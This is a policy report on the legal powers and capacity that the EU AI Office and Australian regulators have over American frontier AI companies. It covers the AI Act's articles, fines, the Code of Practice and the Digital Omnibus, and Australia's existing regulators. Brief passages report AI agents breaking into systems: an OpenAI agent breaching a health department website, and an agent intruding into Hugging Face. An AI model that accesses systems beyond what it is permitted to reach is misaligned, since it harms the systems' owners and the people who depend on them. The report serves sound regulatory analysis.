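# European and Australian Oversight of American AI Companies: Legal Powers, Capacity and the Ability to Set Limits

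## American AI models, foreign regulators, and what it means to set a limit

Frontier AI models are the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the leading model of two years ago would no longer count as one. In 2026 American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make nearly all of them. Most are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

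People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, but American and Chinese companies control most of the infrastructure behind it. Governments elsewhere have to protect their citizens from the faults and misuse of models that a foreign company can change overnight. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and its powers to enforce that law against the makers of such models took effect on 2 August 2026. Australia has announced a regulator but has not yet passed the law that would create it.

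### How a model reaches its users

A developer trains a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, requires a copy of the weights and enough chips, and anyone who has both can do it. Inference uses chips every time a user sends a question.

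Users abroad reach frontier models in three main ways. Members of the public open an app or website such as ChatGPT. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers, so a bank's help desk may run on an American model without showing its name. Large organisations often buy the same access from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which runs the model in its own data centres. API access was the most common form of release for notable models in 2025, accounting for 45 of 95, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field.

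On all three routes, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and customers only send questions and receive answers. Whoever holds the weights can therefore replace the model with a new version, change what it refuses to do, raise the price, close the service to one country or shut it down, and the change takes effect from each customer's next request.

*Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, describes how American AI companies might tighten their terms of use, raise prices once Australian customers depend on them, or decline to offer their best models in a market as small as Australia's. Something like the last of these has already happened. Anthropic held its Mythos Preview model back from general release and gave it first to the US government and a few mostly American firms.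 Australian organisations got access only when the scheme expanded. OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, to users it had vetted.

Hosting American AI in a domestic data centre gives a government less control than it might seem to. Australia's GovAI platform, which serves government agencies, runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and Amazon will operate the country's A$2 billion Top Secret cloud when it opens, probably in 2027. In the A$7 billion partnership between OpenAI and the Australian data centre company NEXTDC, the building is Australian but the models run on Microsoft's infrastructure. Merchant thinks that contracts and Australian jurisdiction over a provider's local business would give Canberra ways to resist an American instruction to cut off service, though no guarantee of winning. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare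 47 countries and territories and conclude more generally that a government does not control an activity just because the activity takes place, or the firm behind it is headquartered, on its territory.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot take the copies back. This protects users from a sudden withdrawal, but it also means that a regulator's order to the developer does not affect copies already in circulation. Open-weight models also trail the most advanced models, as Merchant notes, and their users depend on developers continuing to publish new ones. A government can sometimes arrange for a company to install a closed model's weights on the government's secure systems, but the copy becomes outdated, and each new version requires another transfer.

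### Where the models and the chips are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, keeps an index of AI model capabilities. Every model at the frontier of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. The lab has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.

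Europe's own position is weaker. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race* counts 63 of the world's 64 best language models as American or Chinese. The exception is Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026. It performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

The field looks a little more open in Stanford HAI's figures, which list 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and two from Europe. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba with 11. But "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier" because it includes models that are historically important or often cited, and the list is hand-picked rather than complete.

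Computing power, or compute, follows a similar pattern, whether measured by where the chips are or by who owns them. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. The closeness of the 72% and 71% figures is a coincidence. Ownership matters more to a regulator in Brussels or Canberra because American companies own many chips in other countries. An American-owned data centre in Sydney, for example, counts as Australian by location but American by ownership.

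The ownership figures do not cover every chip, and they convert different makes into a common unit, so the exact shares are uncertain, but American companies clearly lead. American firms bought almost four-fifths of the world's AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the bank MUFG, charts estimates for 2025–26 that put the EU's share of computing power below 5%. American companies run 87 of the world's AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to an Oxford University count reported by GZERO Media.

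The frontier AI companies that European and Australian regulators deal with are almost all American. If one left the market, its customers could switch to another American supplier, a Chinese one, or a European model that is about a year behind.

### The main actors

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Act defines these as models that can do many kinds of task and go into many products, and it sets extra duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Commission decision that created the office, which the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) dates to 24 January 2024, places it inside the Commission's department for communications networks and technology, so it is not an independent agency. Since August, the office has had the power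 to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Australia has no general AI law. Its regulators apply statutes that mostly don't mention AI. According to Australia's AI Safety Institute, these cover privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination. The regulators include the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the privacy commissioner and the eSafety Commissioner, who handles online harm.

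The Australian AISI is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It tests models, advises the regulators and takes part in joint testing with other countries. It cooperates with some AI companies under memorandums of understanding, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would create a dedicated AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government was responding to a June breach of a health department website by an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. The Australian AISI would assess models and the regulator would enforce the rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the plan depends on future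 legislation.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, has become the usual point of comparison for government testing. It tests models using access that companies grant voluntarily. Merchant puts its budget at £66 million (A$132 million) a year, compared with A$7.5 million for its Australian counterpart.

The US Commerce Department administers most controls on the export of sensitive technology. The US government used this kind of power in June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates how useful frontier models are for cyberattacks and for making weapons of mass destruction.

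OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also develop large models. Microsoft and Amazon matter here mainly as cloud companies, because much of the world uses other firms' models through their data centres.

### Capacity and limits

People asking whether a government can "control" AI can easily confuse governance capacity with setting a limit. Governance capacity is the staff, skills, money, access and computing power that a public body needs to use its legal powers. Setting a limit means making a company do, change or stop something when it would not have chosen to.

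A government body can have substantial capacity but no legal power. The UK AISI has many times the funding of its Australian counterpart and tests models that few outsiders see, but it could not intervene if a company declined to hand over its next model or released it despite a bad result. The EU AI Office may have the opposite problem, with legal powers but too little capacity to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement ahead and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

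The words "by choice" rule out some cases that look like limits. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, it accepted a tighter restriction than most regulators have asked for, but it could have decided otherwise. Similarly, if a government laboratory finds a fault in a model and the developer repairs it within a week, the laboratory has done something useful. But it has not set a limit if the developer would have repaired the fault anyway on learning of it.

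The definition can also count cases in which no official visibly acts, such as when a company drops a feature from its European version because it expects an investigation. These cases are hard to identify because outsiders seldom know why a company acted as it did, and companies have reasons to describe a forced change as voluntary. The best evidence of a limit is a case in which the company objected and then complied.

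### Five steps of oversight

To set a limit on a frontier model, a public authority has to do five things. Suppose a new model can guide people with little training through breaking into a hospital's network.

1. Learn of the model or the incident. The authority has to find out that a risky model exists, or that something has gone wrong, while there is still time to act. The hospital knows that someone has locked its records. It may have no idea that a model planned the attack, and the only proof may lie in the company's logs.

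2. Get access. With an ordinary customer's account, testers can put questions to the model and see what it answers. To learn what the model could do if someone got round its safeguards, they may need a version without them, the company's own test results, or the weights.

3. Judge the risk. This takes skilled people, computing power and a standard to judge by. Testers have to work out how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do with free tools, and someone has to decide how much is too much.

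4. Require a change. The authority may want the company to block certain requests, delay a release or repair a safeguard. It needs a legal power to order this, a penalty that a very rich company would rather avoid, and a way to check that the company has done it.

5. Stop the service. If the company will not or cannot make the model safe, the authority has to be able to end its use within its own territory. With a closed model the company could do this quickly, so the difficulty is making it obey, or making the cloud companies that carry the model obey. With open weights the copies stay where they are. In either case hospitals and businesses that have come to rely on the model lose it too.

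The rest of this report assesses each law or institution by which of these five steps it allows a government to complete against a company unwilling to cooperate.

People disagree about how far Brussels and Canberra can get through those steps against an American company. Some think the laws already in force are enough, and some think Australia needs a new regulator. Others think Washington and the companies will decide the matter, or that Europe and Australia will have little say until they build their own AI or act together with other countries.

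## The view that EU law already gives Brussels the power to set limits

The European Commission is the leading supporter of the view that existing law is enough. Since August it has had enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models, including the power to make a company withdraw a model from the European market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The Commission's case depends on the claims that American companies will accept European rules rather than give up European customers, and that the AI Act contains every legal power Brussels might need over them.

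### Access to the European market

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the first claim in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*, which she expanded into a book in 2020. She wanted to explain why companies around the world follow EU rules on matters such as chemicals and privacy when no treaty obliges them to. She argued that a government can regulate foreign companies through its own market if five conditions hold. The market has to be so large that companies won't give it up. The government needs the expertise and penalties to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules have to govern something that cannot move away, such as consumers. A company that wants customers in France has to follow the rules that apply there, whereas an investor can take money to a laxer country. Finally, the company has to find it easier to make one product to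 the strictest standard than to make several.

Frontier AI meets most of these conditions. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It fits the condition about a single product less well. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and has little reason to train another for Europe, so a European rule about training or testing will tend to change the model for everyone. But the developer can switch off a feature or tighten a safeguard in a single country.

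In 2023 the Italian data protection authority, acting under the EU's privacy law, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy at the end of March. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with fuller privacy information, an age check for Italian users, and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. The regulator made OpenAI change its product, but OpenAI made some of the changes only for Italy or Europe.

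In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tested whether Bradford's argument applies to AI. They concluded that parts of the EU's rules would probably spread, particularly through large American technology companies that sell what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They were working from the Commission's first draft, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, so their finding supports the claim about frontier AI only indirectly. Most of the American frontier developers signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. But in 2024 Meta kept the image-reading versions of its Llama models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, while it continued to sell advertising there.

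Brussels can set a limit in Europe without its rules spreading worldwide if a company would rather alter its model for Europeans than lose them as customers. If the company leaves instead, the risk from Europeans' own use of the model falls, but they also lose its benefits. Leaving does much less to protect Europeans from attackers elsewhere. A criminal outside the EU could still use the model to break into a European hospital, and to reduce that risk the EU depends on companies changing the product for everyone.

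### Which companies and models the Act covers

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this includes supply through an API, a cloud service, a download or the company's own chatbot. The Act therefore covers an American laboratory that supplies its model to European users by any of the usual routes, wherever its servers are.

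Article 54 of the Act (European Union, 2024) also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before release. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the office why. This gives the office a contact in the EU, but the fines in Article 101 fall on the provider, not the representative.

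The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it. The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which Article 51 defines as those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 of them a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, would take about 317 years to perform 10^25, and 10,000 such chips would take about 12 days.

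The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets before large training runs, so they will often have to notify while the model is still in training. A company can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model's capabilities show it poses none despite the computing power used, but the Commission may reject the argument, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are equivalent.

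A regulator can count operations before anyone has seen what the model can do. The count is a poor measure of danger, though, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. The Commission can designate smaller models to address this, but it first has to identify them. It says in *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* that it is reviewing the threshold.

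### What providers must do

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep up-to-date technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that publish their weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

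Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards as a hostile user would; assess and mitigate systemic risks; record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. According to Help Net Security, the Commission wants the most advanced developers to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

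Neither article fixes a level of risk above which a company may not release a model. In the hospital example, the provider would have to look for the danger and act on it, but the text does not define how much help to an attacker is too much. The Act is in this respect looser than a food regulation that bans a chemical above a set concentration. A company that has tested its model and added some safeguards can argue that it has complied, and the Commission would have to show that those measures were inadequate.

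### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is meant to supply much of the missing detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers only models with systemic risk. Companies that sign this chapter write a framework for judging dangerous capabilities, apply it to each model, and normally send the AI Office a report on the model before release. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days if a model may have been involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which could include an attack that shut down a hospital. The Code requires signatories to state a limit on the risk they will accept and keep to it, but they set the criteria for that limit themselves.

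*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's AI company, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act bind Meta, as they do Google, even though Meta refused to sign the Code. Meta has to show by some other means that it complies. Lawfare notes that under the Commission's guidelines signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

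The Code gives its signatories limited protection. In the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, the legislators state that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that the company broke the law. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether the Code is adequate and publishes the result.

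### From a warning to a recall

The AI Office can learn of a danger in several ways. The provider may report it under Article 55, or a business that has built its own product on the model may complain. Under Article 90, a Scientific Panel can also send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the test for systemic risk but has not been treated as a systemic-risk model. The panel must include its reasons and the relevant facts in the alert. It has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel cannot order a company to give it information, but it can ask the Commission to send a request for information on its behalf.

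Requests for information are the usual first formal step. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office may demand the documentation that providers must keep and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Companies may answer through lawyers but remain responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request, but does not have to.

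If the information is insufficient, the office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may also do so to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can request access to the model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

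That phrase leaves a good deal open, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, gives the details. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Testers in the hospital case could therefore ask for a version without its usual safeguards, if the company's staff have one. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, a company could see the testers' questions and fix only the faults they probe. The experts must be independent of the provider, and the Commission has to look at any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

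EU law lets Brussels request more access to a model than almost any other outside body can. Brussels still needs the company to cooperate, because the weights usually sit in American data centres where EU officials have no authority. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it but cannot take access by force.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In practice, these requests are orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The article sets no condition for a withdrawal beyond the general one that the measure must be necessary and appropriate.

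The first item on the list covers Articles 53 and 54 but oddly omits Article 55, which deals with systemic risk. If a company skipped the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires, the Commission could not use the first item to order the testing. It would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern, use the more drastic power to restrict the model, or fine the company for the infringement. This probably matters little in a real emergency, when an evaluation would come first anyway, but in ordinary cases it makes poor safety work more cumbersome to correct than poor paperwork.

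Most cases may end without an order. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. It may reopen the proceedings if the company breaks its promise. Lawfare compares this with EU competition law, in which companies often promise to change their conduct to avoid a formal finding against them. A binding promise would meet this report's definition of a limit if the company made it only because of pressure from the Commission.

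The July regulation also lets the Commission act before it has finished, or even formally opened, a case. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects, it can order interim measures on preliminary evidence of an infringement, including keeping a model off the market. This would be the fastest route in the hospital case, but it may also be the easiest for a company to challenge in court. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that authorise it to settle the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines. Neither mentions interim bans, and Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine. A company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that Parliament and the member states had not granted. The Commission could answer that any workable procedure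 needs emergency measures, and that the Act itself supports an order based on an infringement of it.

Article 94 gives providers the safeguards of the EU's general law on product surveillance. An authority must give its reasons and, except in urgent cases, allow at least ten working days for a reply before it acts. Before a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations of up to 50 pages. The company may then see the documents in the file, with business secrets protected. The reply periods are short, but the Commission has no deadline for completing an investigation. It has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and this period restarts each time it takes a step such as requesting documents, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

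### How large the fines can be

Sources disagree on the maximum fine. Lawfare gives 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million for breaches of a provider's duties, and 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request for information or denying access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets a single maximum of 3% of turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. That maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, disobeying a measure, and refusing access. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the 1% tier under Article 99, for false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products.

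If the maximum fine for refusing access were 1%, a company hiding a violation might find it cheaper to keep the Commission out than to let it in and face a fine of up to 3% for what it found. When the same maximum applies to both, refusing access doesn't lower the maximum fine.

Alphabet reported revenue of $402.8 billion for 2025, so the Commission could fine it at most 3% of that in 2026, or about $12.1 billion (€10.7 billion at the average exchange rate for 2025). This assumes that the fine is based on the whole group's turnover, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* reads the law. The article of the Act that sets the fine refers only to the provider's turnover, and Alphabet might argue for a narrower figure. OpenAI published no full accounts for 2025, but press reports put its revenue at about $13.1 billion, which gives a maximum of roughly $393 million (€350 million). The alternative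 maximum of €15 million is irrelevant to both companies, since it exceeds 3% of turnover only when turnover is below €500 million.

For any large company, the maximum fine equals about 11 days of sales. Alphabet could have to pay about thirty times as much as OpenAI for the same offence, mostly because of its sales from search and advertising. OpenAI's maximum would grow with its revenue, and a fine imposed in 2027 would be based on its 2026 figures, but a company racing to release the next model might accept a fine of a few hundred million dollars. The maximum is also a smaller share of sales than the 6% allowed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the 4% allowed under its data protection law.

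The Commission imposes these fines itself. Lawfare sees this as a strength, because data protection cases pass through national authorities, some of which have been slow or short of staff. Under the EU treaties, national courts can enforce the Commission's fines, so the Commission could collect from an American company's European subsidiaries and bank accounts. The company can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

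### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers. It postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems and expanded the AI Office's role. The Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which are the products people use. GPT is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built on it. National authorities supervise most systems, but the Omnibus makes the AI Office the only supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The office also gained supervision of systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Other authorities still supervise products under certain EU safety laws, some systems for critical infrastructure, and systems that police forces, border agencies, banks and courts provide or use.

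The office has tools for these systems that it lacks for models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices, with help from the national police if the company obstructs them. They can order a company to preserve data. They can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it obeys. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $55 million a day for Alphabet and $1.8 million for OpenAI. Daily payments suit a refusal to cooperate much better than a single fine, because the total keeps rising. Article 101 mentions such payments in its rules for setting the amount, but its list of powers over model providers includes only fines.

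The Omnibus also gives the office the powers of a product surveillance authority. These include requiring internet companies to restrict access to a website or app when it poses a serious risk that no other effective means can remove. This is the closest the Act comes to letting regulators stop a service whose owner will not cooperate. It could make ChatGPT much harder to reach from the EU, although people using VPNs would get round it, and it would have less effect on the many businesses that use the same model through an API.

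Penalties can also be higher, reaching 7% of turnover for practices that the Act prohibits outright. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also prohibits supplying AI systems meant for making sexual images of real people without their consent. The 1% tier does apply here, to companies that give the office false information about a system. Some of the confusion over Article 101 may come from mixing up the two regimes.

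The duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so for now the office can use its inspections mainly to enforce the bans on certain practices and the rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI. However, information from an inspection may be used for any purpose under the Act, so anything officials found at ChatGPT's offices in Dublin could presumably help a case about the underlying model. The office can carry out inspections only within the EU, and most of the engineers, records and machines are in the United States.

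The Act also requires that the AI Office have adequate resources, subject to the annual budget, but this does not determine how many staff it will get.

### Gaps in the text

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini. Companies replace their leading models several times a year, which should limit the effect of this grace period, but the Commission's guidelines may extend it to newer versions. They treat later development that builds on the same large initial training run as part of the life of the same model. A company could therefore claim the later deadline for a version released in 2026 by arguing that it is an early 2025 model with more training. The Commission could dispute such claims case by case, and the issue ends in August 2027.

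The Act is harder to apply before a model reaches the market, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development at that stage, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some of the worst accidents could happen before release. Soares reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI software. OpenAI called the security incident unprecedented. If a similar break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, its developer could argue that the Act did not yet cover it.

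The Commission replies that its supervision begins before release. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a question-and-answer page, says that companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and that its staff have held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since 2025. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its large training run, and providers are expected to manage systemic risk from then on. This is a reasonable reading of the notification rule, which plainly applies to models that will cross the threshold later. It is less clear that the Commission could use its evaluation power on a model that the company has not yet placed on any market, given the wording of Article 2.

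A company might also keep its best model for itself, using it to write software, do research or train the next model without ever selling access. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission cites the Act's preamble, which exempts a model used only for internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk, so the Commission would say that frontier models are always covered. But a preamble guides the interpretation of a law without creating duties of its own, and the Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. A laboratory in San Francisco that used an unreleased model only in its own offices would have a good argument that it had placed nothing on that market. Until a court decides, the Commission's position is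 weaker here than on models for sale. The same difficulty would arise with a model that a company released only to selected American customers, as Anthropic at first largely did with Mythos Preview.

The Act leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A model that a company sells both to the public and to an army remains under the Act for its public uses, so OpenAI or Google could not take a general product out of the Commission's reach by signing a defence contract. But the exclusion would cover a special version for intelligence agencies, however capable it was at hacking. The Commission can do little about this, because the EU treaties reserve national security to national governments.

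Finally, no one has to approve a frontier model before its release. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the EU without an authorisation, and it must show that the medicine is safe enough. An AI company notifies the Commission, does its own assessment and releases the model when it chooses. The Omnibus provides for checks before release on some high-risk systems, but these cover particular products, not the models underneath. If the AI Office has doubts, it has to gather the evidence and act, usually while people are already using the model.

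The Commission could fairly reply that it has information and powers before a model is released. It should have known about the model for months, signatories to the Code will normally have sent their safety report, and interim measures can keep a model off the market in an emergency. This works best when the company reports honestly and on time. Otherwise, the Commission may learn of the danger only after release. It can still demand the withdrawal of a closed model, but if the company has published the weights, a withdrawal can only stop further downloads.

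## The view that Australia's existing laws and regulators are enough

Australia has no counterpart to the AI Act, and from December 2025 until well into 2026 its government argued it did not need one. Ministers accepted that AI causes harm, but they thought Australian laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety and medicines already covered most of it, and that officials who knew those fields could act sooner than a new body.

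### How the government dropped its mandatory guardrails

The same government had earlier proposed something close to the European approach. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (September 2024) set out ten "guardrails", or duties for companies that develop AI or use it in high-risk settings such as hiring. The department proposed applying them to every general-purpose model, because nobody can foresee all its uses. Developers would have had to test a model before putting it on the market, check it for dangerous capabilities, keep records for regulators and show that they complied. Any company training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have had to disclose the training run to the Australian government.

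The department offered three ways to do this. Parliament could add the guardrails to existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law for existing regulators to enforce, or pass a single AI Act. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk AI.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, disagreed and called for a pause on the guardrails in August 2025, according to a commentary on Mondaq. It wanted regulators to look for gaps in existing law first and treat AI-specific rules as a last resort.

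The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 ruled out a standalone AI Act and did not make the guardrails mandatory, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. The Canberra news site Region (2025) reported that Tim Ayres, the industry minister, described the guardrails as on hold while the government decided their future. The Mondaq commentary treats them as abandoned. Either way, developers had no new duties.

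The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, made existing law the foundation and left each regulator responsible for AI in its own field. It cited a Treasury review that found buyers of AI products have the same consumer protections as other buyers. The government took the same position in its April 2026 response to the Senate committee.

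As assistant minister for science and technology, Andrew Charlton gave the fullest defence of this view in his July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*. He promised "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". For example, a medicines regulator already employs people who can assess a clinical trial, while a new AI agency would have to recruit them. Charlton also allowed for new powers and tougher penalties where existing laws needed them.

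The record partly supports the claim about speed. The guardrails went through 15 months of consultation and review without becoming law. Australia's online safety regulator registered rules for chatbots in September 2025, and they took effect six months later.

### Four regulators and their reach over foreign companies

Each regulator can act against a foreign AI company only if the law connects that company to Australia, and the test for that connection differs between statutes.

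| Regulator and law | Connection to Australia | Maximum penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|
| eSafety Commissioner, Online Safety Act | People in Australia can use the service | A$54.6 million for disobeying a direction to comply with a code |
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), Australian Consumer Law | The conduct happens in Australia, or the company carries on business there | The greatest of A$50 million, three times the gain, or 30% of turnover, as set in 2022 |
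| Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), Privacy Act | The company carries on business in Australia | The same, for a serious breach |
| Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Therapeutic Goods Act | Someone supplies the product in Australia | A$18.2 million for supplying an unregistered medical device |

Australian statutes express many fines in penalty units. The unit rose from A$330 to A$364 on 1 July 2026, according to *Penalty unit increase 1 July 2026*, a notice from CBD, a federal building-energy programme. The eSafety Commissioner's published maximum of A$49.5 million equals 150,000 units at the old rate, so the maximum for conduct since then is A$54.6 million. The figure of 30% of sales in consumer and privacy law applies only if a court cannot work out the company's gain, and it counts only sales connected with Australia.

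#### Online safety

The eSafety Commissioner has the most direct powers over AI services. Industry bodies draft codes under the Online Safety Act, and the commissioner registers them or, if they are inadequate, writes a binding standard instead. A code for search engines has covered AI-generated results since March 2024. A later standard covers the highest-risk generative AI services and the platforms that distribute open-source models. These services must assess risks and try to keep illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, out of prompts and outputs.

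Since March 2026 further codes have required chatbots, including AI companions designed to act as a friend or partner, to keep sexually explicit and self-harm material from children. A company can block the material for everyone or check users' ages. According to eSafety, companion services must also offer crisis and mental health information. In October 2025 eSafety sent formal demands for information to four companion companies, some of which then improved their age checks. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) lists AI chatbots among the regulator's first enforcement priorities.

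A week before the March deadline, Reuters examined the 50 most popular text-based AI products. Nine had introduced or announced age checks, and 11 filtered the material for everyone or planned to block Australians. The other 30 had taken no apparent steps, according to iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*. The regulator said it might act through app stores and search engines, which could help it deal with a small foreign company that ignored its letters.

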